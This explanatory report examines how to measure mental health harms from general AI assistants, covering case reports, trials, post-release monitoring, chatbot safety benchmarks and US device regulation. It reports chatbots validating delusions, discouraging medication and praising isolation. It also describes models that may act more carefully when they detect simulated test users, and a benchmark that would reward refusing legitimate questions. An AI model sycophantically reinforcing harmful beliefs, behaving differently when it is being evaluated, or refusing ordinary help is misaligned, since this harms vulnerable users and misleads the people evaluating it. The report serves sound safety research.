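Deaths are easier to compare with a base rate. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world average, about 100,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it in their last weeks, so a long list of such deaths can't show that ChatGPT contributed to them. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 1,000 additional deaths a year, and nobody could detect that increase by reading news reports.

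In a trial, the comparison group gives the background rate. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports suicidal thoughts in 22.7% of app users, which would look alarming without the 24.4% in the comparison group. The comparison is still uncertain, because the researchers had safety data for only 40% of the app group and 59% of the comparison group.

### What case reports establish

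Case reports can show exactly what a chatbot told someone who was ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who went to hospital after a week of euphoria, grandiose beliefs and almost no sleep. He later gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o. When he asked what mania was, the chatbot's answer included "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic he had been offered, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

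The patient's symptoms had begun after he took a large dose of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. The transcript shows that a widely used assistant endorsed a manic patient's delusions and argued against treatment, but it can't show whether he would have become just as ill without the assistant.

Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

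Larger collections of reports show which problems recur. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, although the form for relatives included a direct question about this, which may have made it more prominent.

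Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal and make no claim about prevalence or causation. This caution is justified because everyone who filled in the form already believed a chatbot had done harm. The clinicians also agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions. The reported harms began most often in mid-2025, shortly after an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but chatbot use and press coverage were also growing at the time.

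In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched patient records instead of relying on volunteers. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one US medical centre, they found 28 (0.013%) whose notes linked chatbot use to worsening psychosis. The true number is probably higher, because a case counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

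Bergson and colleagues' figure measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, although they say the two converge. Theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in one week and of messages. Their comparison between patients is more informative. Of the 28, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychosis patients whose notes mentioned harmless AI use. This may be because people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable, or because clinicians ask more questions when someone first becomes ill. Only three of the 28 appeared to be previously healthy people whose symptoms a chatbot had triggered. In most cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms.

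The evidence on suicide is thinner. Four of the 185 reports described a death, and all four were second-hand. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched an international database of AI incidents drawn from news stories. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one US suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. Against a background of tens of thousands of suicides a year, counts this small mostly reflect which deaths the press reported. Lawsuits may reveal more transcripts but won't provide a comparison group.

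The case evidence is strong enough to conclude that assistants have reinforced delusions and discouraged treatment, and that companies should try to prevent both. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

### Testing whether chatbots are a cause

A *case-control study* starts with people who have suffered the event and compares their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. Suppose 60 of 200 people with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot heavily, compared with 120 of 800 people who had no episode. The odds of heavy use are 60/140 in the first group and 120/680 in the second, so the *odds ratio* is about 2.4. For a rare event, this means heavy users have roughly 2.4 times the risk of other people. But early psychosis can keep people awake and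 talking to a chatbot for weeks before anyone diagnoses it, so the illness may be causing the heavy use. Researchers should therefore measure use from before the first symptoms. They should preferably take it from logs, since patients and families may search their memories harder than healthy people do.

A *self-controlled study* compares different periods in the same person's life, so fixed traits can't distort the result. Suppose 200 people each had one psychiatric admission and one surge in chatbot use in a year. If surges and admissions were unrelated, about 15 admissions would fall in the four weeks after a surge. If 40 did, the weekly rate in those four weeks would be three times the rate in the rest of the year. As in a panel survey, something else may have changed at the same time as chatbot use. The man in Shah and Morrin's report would have counted as a case of heavy use followed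 by admission, although drugs probably explain his illness.

With *linkage to health records*, researchers would follow a defined group of users and count who falls ill, including people who would never answer a survey. Suppose 3 in 10,000 adults develop psychosis each year. Among a million consenting users, there would be about 300 new cases a year. If 5% of users were heavy users and use made no difference to risk, about 15 of those cases would be among heavy users. Thirty would be very unlikely by chance, though researchers would still have to check whether early symptoms had led to the heavy use.

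The best evidence would combine linkage to hospital records with a staggered launch. If a company released a safer model to regions in random order, researchers could compare hospital admissions in regions that had the model with those in regions that didn't yet. Only this kind of follow-up can show whether fewer people come to harm, because tests with simulated crises can show only whether the new model replies better.

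### How trials record harm, and how often they don't

Many trials of digital mental health tools report very little safety data. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) found just 23 eligible trials, of which only six (26%) reported adverse events in their main results paper. Six trials mentioned seriousness, four relatedness and two expectedness. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, cites the 26% figure in its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025).

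With so few trials, the true share could be between about 10% and 48%, but larger reviews support the same conclusion. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, which covers tools for young people, found that 12 of 37 studies described how they had assessed adverse events.

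Researchers detect harm in several ways, and each misses some people. Many look for worsening scores on questionnaires, which don't measure delusions. Some ask participants an open question, and others rely on participants to volunteer a problem. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* found that 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, and that those 15 measured them by dropout numbers. This method misses anyone who got worse but stayed in the study, and wrongly counts people who left because they were bored.

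"No adverse events" can therefore mean that nothing happened or that nobody asked. Careful recording can make a good treatment look worse than a poorly monitored one. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of online therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. Early in the trial, 32% of the therapy group reported mild adverse events such as higher anxiety, compared with 13% of a group that received supportive therapy. By three months, the problems had passed for all but four people. Anxiety is expected in a therapy that has people face what they fear.

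The available data are mildly reassuring about conventional apps. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% deteriorated, and the odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in control groups (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01). *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 individual adverse event reports from 18 evaluations, and the trial teams had judged 29 of them (4.9%) to be related to the intervention or the trial. But 27% of the studies lacked this judgment for at least some events. Most of these products also followed a fixed programme, so they couldn't agree with a user's delusion the way an open-ended assistant can.

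A British standard for trials of digital mental health tools, due in early 2027, will include recommendations on measuring safety, according to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*. Trials of general assistants should follow it too, and should ask every participant the same questions about harm, including those who have stopped using the product.

### Monitoring an assistant after release

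Medicines regulators have long faced the same problem, because a drug can pass its trials and still cause a reaction too rare for the trials to detect. In the UK, patients and clinicians report suspected drug reactions through the Yellow Card scheme, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting to mental health harms from AI. The table adapts the main steps of medicines monitoring to a general assistant.

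| Step | General assistant | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The five events above, with severity and dates | Standard medical terms for suspected reactions |
| Intake | Users, families, clinicians and flagged conversations | Patients, clinicians and manufacturers |
| Causality rating | Timing, content of the replies and other possible causes | Timing, dose, other causes, and whether the reaction stops with the drug |
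| Denominator | Users and hours of support use, for each model version | Prescriptions or sales |
| Alert threshold | More events than the background rate predicts | Often, more reports of one reaction than for other drugs |
| Independent review | Clinicians outside the company, with access to transcripts | The regulator |

*Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* supports letting people report harms from inside the assistant. Relying on clinicians and families to report harms won't be enough, because they may not know what a person told the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. The company has to use classifiers to find such conversations and have people review a sample of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside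 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

Two clinicians should separately rate the link between the chatbot and each serious event, from "unlikely" to "probable", even when one case contains several events. In Shah and Morrin's case, the link to the patient's mania would be "possible" at most, because he was also using drugs. The link to his refusal of medication would be "probable", because the transcript contains the chatbot's advice and he cited it. He improved after staff restricted his chatbot use, but he also slept, took medication and stopped using drugs, so his recovery doesn't show what caused his illness.

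The total number of conversations matters because raw counts of harm rise as more people use AI for support. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that conversations in which the AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of these harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

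The method is useful, but these figures are unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. They also assumed that 0.15% of users were in this position every week, so their estimate of demand depends mainly on the number of users. OpenAI could replace both assumptions with measurements.

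Reviewers should set an alert threshold before the data arrive. In the group of a million linked users, about 25 would develop psychosis in a typical month. Chance alone would produce 38 or more cases in fewer than 1% of months, so 38 is a reasonable threshold for starting an investigation. If the rate doubled, the count would reach the threshold in about 97% of months. If the rate rose by a quarter, the count would reach it in only about 13% of months, so reviewers should also examine yearly totals and analyze heavy users separately. A cluster of unusual cases with similar transcripts should prompt a review whatever the count.

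Monitoring an assistant is harder than monitoring a drug in some ways. A tablet's ingredients stay the same, whereas a company may change its model several times a year, and two people using the same version can have very different conversations. But an AI company has a dated record of every conversation, unless the user or the company has deleted it, while a drug company doesn't know what happened after each dose.

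The bigger difference is legal. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents, but these duties don't apply to an assistant that isn't legally a device. MHRA's example of such an incident is a therapy chatbot enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions. In the US, speakers at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025 called for national registries and independent testing of generative mental health devices, but the meeting excluded general-purpose tools. Reporting laws written for AI also have gaps. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident omits many harms, and that California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only events such as catastrophes and security breaches.

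The MHRA has made it clearer on the Yellow Card website that people can report problems with digital mental health products. Extending the scheme to ChatGPT would bring in cases quickly, but calculating rates from them would require OpenAI to disclose how many people in the UK use ChatGPT for support, how heavily, and with which model.

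## Testing a model's replies without following users

Monitoring after release detects harm only once people have suffered it, and a trial takes months. A developer choosing between two versions of a model this week needs a faster method. Many developers therefore put the model through conversations about distress and grade its replies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one automated test of this kind at about $220 per model.

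The resulting score is a *surrogate measure*, which is quick to obtain and stands in for the outcome of interest. Surrogates can be misleading. For example, a test of empathy would have ranked the chatbot in Li's trial above the human peers, even though the peers did more to reduce loneliness.

### From a simulated user to a score

The simplest tests send a model one scripted message and grade the reply. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* describes a test of 28 models with five such messages. But people may reveal a crisis gradually or only in passing, so many newer tests have another language model play the user over many turns.

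Staff at the mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. It uses 100 user profiles that clinicians checked. Thirty describe people at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. These people also vary in age, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each person in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several neat paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed the model to write as the person in the profile would, and to leave the conversation if the chatbot stopped being useful.

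Another model grades each conversation using a scoring guide that clinicians developed. The grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot made particular mistakes, starting with the most serious. The answers determine how the chatbot is rated on noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the person to human help, being supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. Each rating is "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", unless no risk came up.

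Such ratings are of little use if competent graders disagree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A consensus is easier to match than one clinician's ratings because it reduces the effect of individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

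Agreement figures look higher when they aren't corrected for chance. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated grader matched clinicians on 94.2% of items. But if a chatbot passes 95% of items, two graders who assign passes at random at that rate will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

### A warm reply that fails on safety

Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, describe a simulated user who wanted encouragement to extend a run of days without speaking to anyone. Several models praised the isolation, one calling it "fierce independence". Suppose a reply says that being tired of people makes sense, admires the user's independence and proposes aiming for 30 days. On the study's six scales, which run from 0 to 2, it might score like this:

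| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 2 | Recognises and accepts the user's feelings |
| Constructive support | 0 | Offers no way of coping except more isolation |
| Ethical safety | 0 | Encourages a harmful goal |
| Risk recognition | 0 | Treats a warning sign as a strength |
| Referral | 0 | Suggests nobody to talk to |
| Boundary integrity | 0 | Goes along with a request it should decline |

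Adding a helpline number would raise the referral score, but the reply would still encourage the user to avoid people for a month.

Lalwani and Salam gave six models 80 synthetic messages, each asking for support with something unhealthy. Each model answered every message once with no instructions, once with instructions to be supportive, and once with instructions to validate the user's feelings strongly. GPT-4o graded the 1,440 replies, and the researchers checked 144 by hand. Strong validation raised average empathy from 1.69 to 1.84, but the average of the four safety scores fell from about 1.44 to 1.04. Instructions to be supportive raised empathy just as much, to 1.85, with no significant loss of safety.

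The trade-off is avoidable, since Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe under the strongest instruction, while Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe. The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the messages so that simply agreeing would be wrong.

### What users like and what clinicians notice

Users can miss what clinicians see in a reply, although asking users which replies they prefer would be cheaper than writing a scoring guide. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post in three ways: without instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models then graded how far each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed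 the person's account of what had happened and who was in the wrong.

Instructing the model to act as a friend or a therapist made its replies more soothing. Compared with the uninstructed model, the friend role increased endorsement of people's views by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist role reduced it by 0.10. When 94 US adults read a sample of the replies, they rated all three kinds about equally helpful, at 2.7 to 2.9 out of 4. Even when asked to look for endorsement, most raters missed it in 12 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore release the friend version without noticing how much more it endorsed users' views.

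The experts' judgements are an imperfect standard too. Their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, and 30 instances is a small sample. Endorsement can also be the right response, for example when someone has been treated badly but doubts it. The study shows that users and clinicians notice different things, but it didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whose judgement better predicts how people fare.

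### How recent models score

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, is one of the most widely used tests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have cited it in documents about their models. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. K-Bench covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and compares 33 models in 125 configurations. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated patients to test how well models conduct therapy conversations.

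| Test | What the model does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Psych (August 2026) | Writes one reply in each of 610 conversations | Kimi K2.6 63%, GPT-5.5 62%, Claude Opus 5 62%, Grok 4.5 61%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61%, Claude Fable 5 59% |
| K-Bench (September 2026) | Talks to 200 simulated users for up to 20 turns each | Highest overall: GPT-5.5, 99 out of 100. Highest on handling risk: Claude Fable 5, 96 out of 100 |
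| MindEval (November 2025) | Talks to simulated patients over many turns | All 12 models averaged below 4 out of 6 |

GPT-5.5 scored 99 on one test and 62 on another. The tests use different scoring guides, and neither score measures how safe the model is overall. The tests also rank models differently. Claude Fable 5 led K-Bench on risk but came sixth on HealthBench-Psych, so a company can truthfully quote whichever test makes its model look better. Only 19 of the 610 HealthBench-Psych conversations are mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the largest group concerns mental health around pregnancy and birth.

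Small gaps between the top models mean little, since the top five on HealthBench-Psych are statistically tied and the leaders on K-Bench's overall score are 0.01 points apart. Models differ much more in whether they ask the questions needed to understand a danger, where K-Bench scores range from 22 to 93. Bentley and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often didn't ask these questions. In 53% of clinicians' ratings, the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe.

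Using a newer model or adding instructions doesn't reliably improve scores. In three model families, the newest release that Flathers and colleagues tested scored below its predecessor. Vowels and colleagues found that telling a model to act therapeutically raised its risk score in 24 comparisons and lowered it in 37. A score therefore applies only to the version, instructions and settings tested. Consumer products may also add memory, safety filters and crisis pop-ups, which K-Bench and VERA-MH leave out.

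The worst replies seem to be getting rarer. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help visibly distressed users with tasks such as writing farewell notes, sometimes while urging them to seek support in the same reply. In a separate test described in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than vaguer signs.

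### Simulated users who are too easy

A chatbot can earn a high safety score because nothing dangerous came up in the test conversations. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4o chatbot to deliver behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan rewarding activities. They also used GPT-4o to simulate the young people in 48 sessions. Ten psychotherapists, most of them trainees, rated the safety of the chatbot's messages at 5.90 out of 6 and its delivery of the treatment at 4.03.

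The same experts gave the simulated users 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. The simulated users readily suggested activities they might enjoy, but one expert said real patients usually start by saying they can't think of any. Some profiles included suicidal thoughts, but no simulated user disclosed them explicitly, so the chatbot never had to follow its crisis instructions. Its near-perfect safety rating therefore doesn't measure how well it handles a crisis. Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend testing with scripted users who move from vague hopelessness to explicit suicidal thoughts.

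Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' messages with those of real people and found substantial overlap. But all 50 real conversations came from people at no apparent risk, so the comparison can't show that the simulated suicidal users were realistic.

Results from real conversations can differ greatly from test results. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Ash, the purpose-built chatbot, on published safety tests and in 20,000 real conversations. On one test, Ash answered 11% of suicide-related questions directly, compared with 54% for GPT-5. In the real conversations, clinicians found only three mentions of self-harm that had not triggered crisis resources. The researchers, most of whom work for Ash's maker, conclude that tests overstate how often such a product fails.

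That may be true, but the figures measure different mistakes. Ash ran with its separate safety filter in the real conversations but not in the tests. The paper also counts direct answers as "enabling or harmful content", even though one of the questions was "What recommendations do you have for someone having suicidal thoughts?" A chatbot that avoided every question would get a perfect score on that test without helping the person asking.

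### Shared blind spots and slow harm

A grading model trained on similar text to the chatbot may miss the same faults. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four grading models caught 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. When GPT-4o was the grader, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Developers should therefore have clinicians regrade a sample whenever they test a new model. In Flathers and colleagues' study, graders from three companies ranked the 20 models almost identically. Bias towards a company's own models therefore probably does not explain the rankings, though all three graders could still miss the same faults.

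Developers can also train a model on a test, deliberately or not. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its profiles are public and fixed, while K-Bench keeps its profiles secret. Secrecy doesn't help if the model detects simulated users from their unnaturally tidy conversations and behaves more carefully with them than with real people. A developer could check for this by matching real conversations from consenting users with simulated ones that contain similar disclosures, then grading both the same way. A much higher failure rate with real users would be a warning sign.

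Tests of single replies miss harm that builds up. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes 810 simulated conversations in which worrying chatbot behaviour often accumulated over several replies, especially with users with mania or psychosis. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite people to keep talking as they showed more signs of suicide risk.

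*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replaces simulated users with real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. At each point in a transcript, the model being tested writes the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour when it received more of the earlier conversation. Every model did better than the original transcripts on measures such as sycophancy, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly, so some of this improvement would be regression to the mean.

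Replays are also limited because the user's next message always comes from the original transcript. A model that would have persuaded someone to get some sleep gets no credit for how the conversation might have changed. Each replay also covers at most 20 messages, whereas a delusion may develop over weeks. Testing for a delusion that develops this slowly would require simulated users who return day after day to an assistant with memory.

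### Checking scores against people's lives

To validate a score, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models and show that the models with better scores produce better outcomes. They would need several models, because any two will differ in other ways too. They could then check whether larger gaps in score go with larger gaps in wellbeing. Comparing good and bad conversations with a single model can't replace this, since people with simpler problems may get better replies and also recover sooner.

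If a 20-point gap in score produces a 2-point gap on the WHO-5, or 0.1 standard deviations, detecting it would take about 1,600 people per model. A 5-point gap in score would take about 25,600 if the benefit shrinks in proportion, so researchers should start with models whose scores are far apart. For a suicide-safety score, they would have to count serious events instead of using the WHO-5.

The studies behind K-Bench, HealthBench-Psych and VERA-MH don't show that higher-scoring models leave people better off. Vowels and colleagues say they didn't measure symptoms or whether people sought help, and Flathers and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of safety or benefit. Trials that randomised a model's behaviour, such as those by Ibrahim and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues, provide only limited evidence on this question, because the changes they tested had little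 or no effect on mood or wellbeing.

Some tests are useful without this validation. Developers don't need a trial to justify stopping a model from helping a suicidal person plan an attempt, and one such reply in a test is enough reason to delay a release. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence. K-Bench includes 160 simulated users at risk, and by the rule of three, a model that never failed with them could still fail up to 1.9% of the time with similar users. If it failed that often with the users OpenAI counted as showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would fail about 28,000 people a week for every billion users.

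A developer with a good score can claim that a named version of its model, with stated instructions, followed a particular clinical guide in a given share of simulated conversations. It can also claim that the model did better than an earlier version on the same test, if the gap is larger than chance would explain. It can't claim on this evidence that the assistant is safe for people in crisis or improves wellbeing.

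## Deciding whether an assistant is a medical device

A company decides how much evidence to collect about a general-purpose assistant, unless the law treats the assistant as a medical device. Device makers must follow rules on labelling, quality control and reporting of harm, and many must show that a product is safe and works before they sell it. In the US, the UK and the EU, whether software is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, so the same model can be a device under one brand and an ordinary consumer product under another.

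### The US definition and the exclusion for healthy living

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can qualify as a device in two main ways. A product qualifies if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, ease, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. It also qualifies if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body, provided it doesn't work mainly through chemical action, as a drug does.

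Much support use is unrelated to disease. In the discussion document for its November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA defined mental illnesses as the disorders in the standard US psychiatric manual, which involve significant distress or disability. Loneliness after a move to a new city usually doesn't meet that definition. But the second route to device status is broad, since anything that calms a person arguably affects a function of the body.

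Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device for software in 2016. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software functions intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as long as they are unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Because the exclusion applies to functions, one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

*FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation at the advisory meeting, gives the example of an app that offers daily motivational tips to reduce stress, which is not a medical device. It also describes an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside clinician-supervised treatment, which the FDA actively regulates as a device.

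### How the FDA works out what a maker intends

The FDA regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (Code of Federal Regulations, section 801.4, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of this intent can come from what they say, how they design the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

The Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), in which the FDA issued the current text, gives examples. A product's name can amount to a claim, as "CardioCalm" would for a device that supposedly helps the heart. A product's design can reveal an unstated purpose if it has a feature that only makes sense for that purpose. Circumstances can also reveal a purpose. In one US court case, people had sold balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, outside a rock concert. Buyers could tell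 from the setting what the gas was for, so the sellers didn't need a label.

For an assistant, claims would include advertisements, app-store descriptions and executives' public statements. A built-in eight-week programme for panic attacks would be evidence from design, and selling subscriptions to psychiatric clinics would be evidence from distribution.

Judges in two criminal cases told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information. A disclaimer such as "not a substitute for therapy" helps a company under that standard but doesn't settle the question. In one case, the jury convicted people who sold synthetic drugs labelled "not for human consumption".

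Safety measures probably don't count as evidence that a company intends its assistant to be a medical device. The FDA said that if a firm sends clinicians extra warnings about an unapproved use of a drug, the agency would not treat those warnings as evidence that the firm intends that use. By the same reasoning, OpenAI shouldn't be considered a device maker just because ChatGPT shows a crisis helpline to someone who mentions suicide. The opposite rule would discourage companies from adding such protections.

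Some companies and trade groups argue that only promotional claims should count in deciding whether a product is a medical device. The FDA rejects this, citing a 1976 congressional report that allowed officials to consider how people use a product. The Supreme Court left the question open in a 2000 tobacco case, although four dissenting justices agreed with the FDA. A company that made no medical claims could therefore challenge the FDA's reading in court.

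### When a company knows about unadvertised uses

OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on support use, so they can't deny knowing about it. A sentence in section 801.4 about this kind of knowledge begins with a general rule that intent may be shown when, with the company's knowledge, a product is "offered or used for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised".

The sentence then makes an exception for devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or exempted from the usual notification before sale. A company is not treated as intending an unapproved use of such a device solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. For example, the exception would protect the maker of an authorised insomnia app if it learned that doctors were also prescribing the app for depression.

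ChatGPT meets neither condition. The FDA has never authorised or exempted it as a device, and most people who use it for support are consumers, not clinicians. The FDA confirmed in a footnote to the 2021 rule that its position on knowledge does not apply to products without at least one lawful medical use. The exception exists because the FDA generally avoids interfering with clinicians' judgment about individual patients, and no clinician is involved when someone confides in ChatGPT.

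A chatbot that was never authorised therefore falls under the general rule, which lets the FDA use the company's knowledge as evidence, but that knowledge doesn't automatically make the chatbot a device. Section 801.4 used to require a maker that knew about an unapproved use to provide adequate labelling for it, but the FDA removed that requirement in 2021.

Courts have usually relied on actual use together with other evidence. In a 1992 case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. The court found that they were devices, partly because the only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use. The gloves also came with a type of cornstarch used only for medical gloves. By contrast, support makes up only a small share of ChatGPT conversations, and much of that support has nothing to do with a disorder. The FDA could cite OpenAI's knowledge of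 how people use ChatGPT as evidence, but that knowledge alone would make a weak case.

Evidence of benefit could strengthen the case that an assistant is a medical device. The FDA says that claims matter most for products such as honey, which have no therapeutic effect, and that a lack of claims doesn't protect a product that does affect the body. If large trials confirmed that ChatGPT relieves depression, OpenAI might find it harder to argue that making no claims about depression keeps ChatGPT from being a medical device.

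Section 801.4 also requires a distributor or seller that intends a product for a different use than its original maker did to supply adequate labelling for that use. A start-up that turned another company's general model into a depression treatment would therefore be responsible for the new purpose, even if the model's developer had never mentioned depression.

### The general wellness policy

The FDA also does not enforce device rules for many products that might legally be devices. Its policy defines a *general wellness product* as one that the maker intends only for general wellness and that poses a low risk to users and others. *General Wellness* (2026), the guidance the FDA revised in January, says the agency does not intend to examine whether such products are devices or whether they comply with device rules.

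Makers of these products can make two kinds of claim. Some, such as claims to promote relaxation, manage stress or boost self-esteem, mention no disease. Others link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition, using wording such as "may help living well with". That link has to be generally accepted, for example in peer-reviewed research or official statements by medical organisations.

Under *enforcement discretion*, a regulator chooses not to apply device rules to some low-risk products that may legally be devices. The exclusion in section 520(o) instead removes certain software functions from the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, a briefing for the US Congress, places software for a healthy lifestyle under the exclusion and software with lifestyle claims about a disease under enforcement discretion. The FDA can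 end its discretion by changing its policy, but only Congress can remove the exclusion.

The FDA's own examples show how small changes in wording can move a product from one level to another.

| What the software does or claims | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Plays music to "soothe and relax" and to "manage stress" | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | Allowed under the general wellness policy |
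| Gives patients diagnosed with anxiety a coping technique as a "Skill of the Day" | Enforcement discretion under a separate software policy |
| "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Outside the general wellness policy |
| Provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside supervised care | Regulated as a device |

A general assistant can do something like all five if a user asks. The categories suit products with fixed functions, but ChatGPT's functions depend partly on what people type.

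### Whether a chatbot is low risk

The 2026 revision was mainly about wearable devices. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA kept the two-part test but interpreted it more flexibly. Non-invasive products that estimate values such as blood pressure can now qualify if the results are only for wellness and the products meet several other conditions.

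The guidance has no chatbot example. It does not treat a product as low-risk if the product pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as lasers, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also recommends checking whether it actively regulates products of the same type. Chatbots don't pierce the skin and aren't implants, but people disagree about whether their conversation could endanger users without specific controls. The FDA regulates computerised behavioural therapy, so a wellness chatbot that closely resembles it is less likely to qualify as low-risk.

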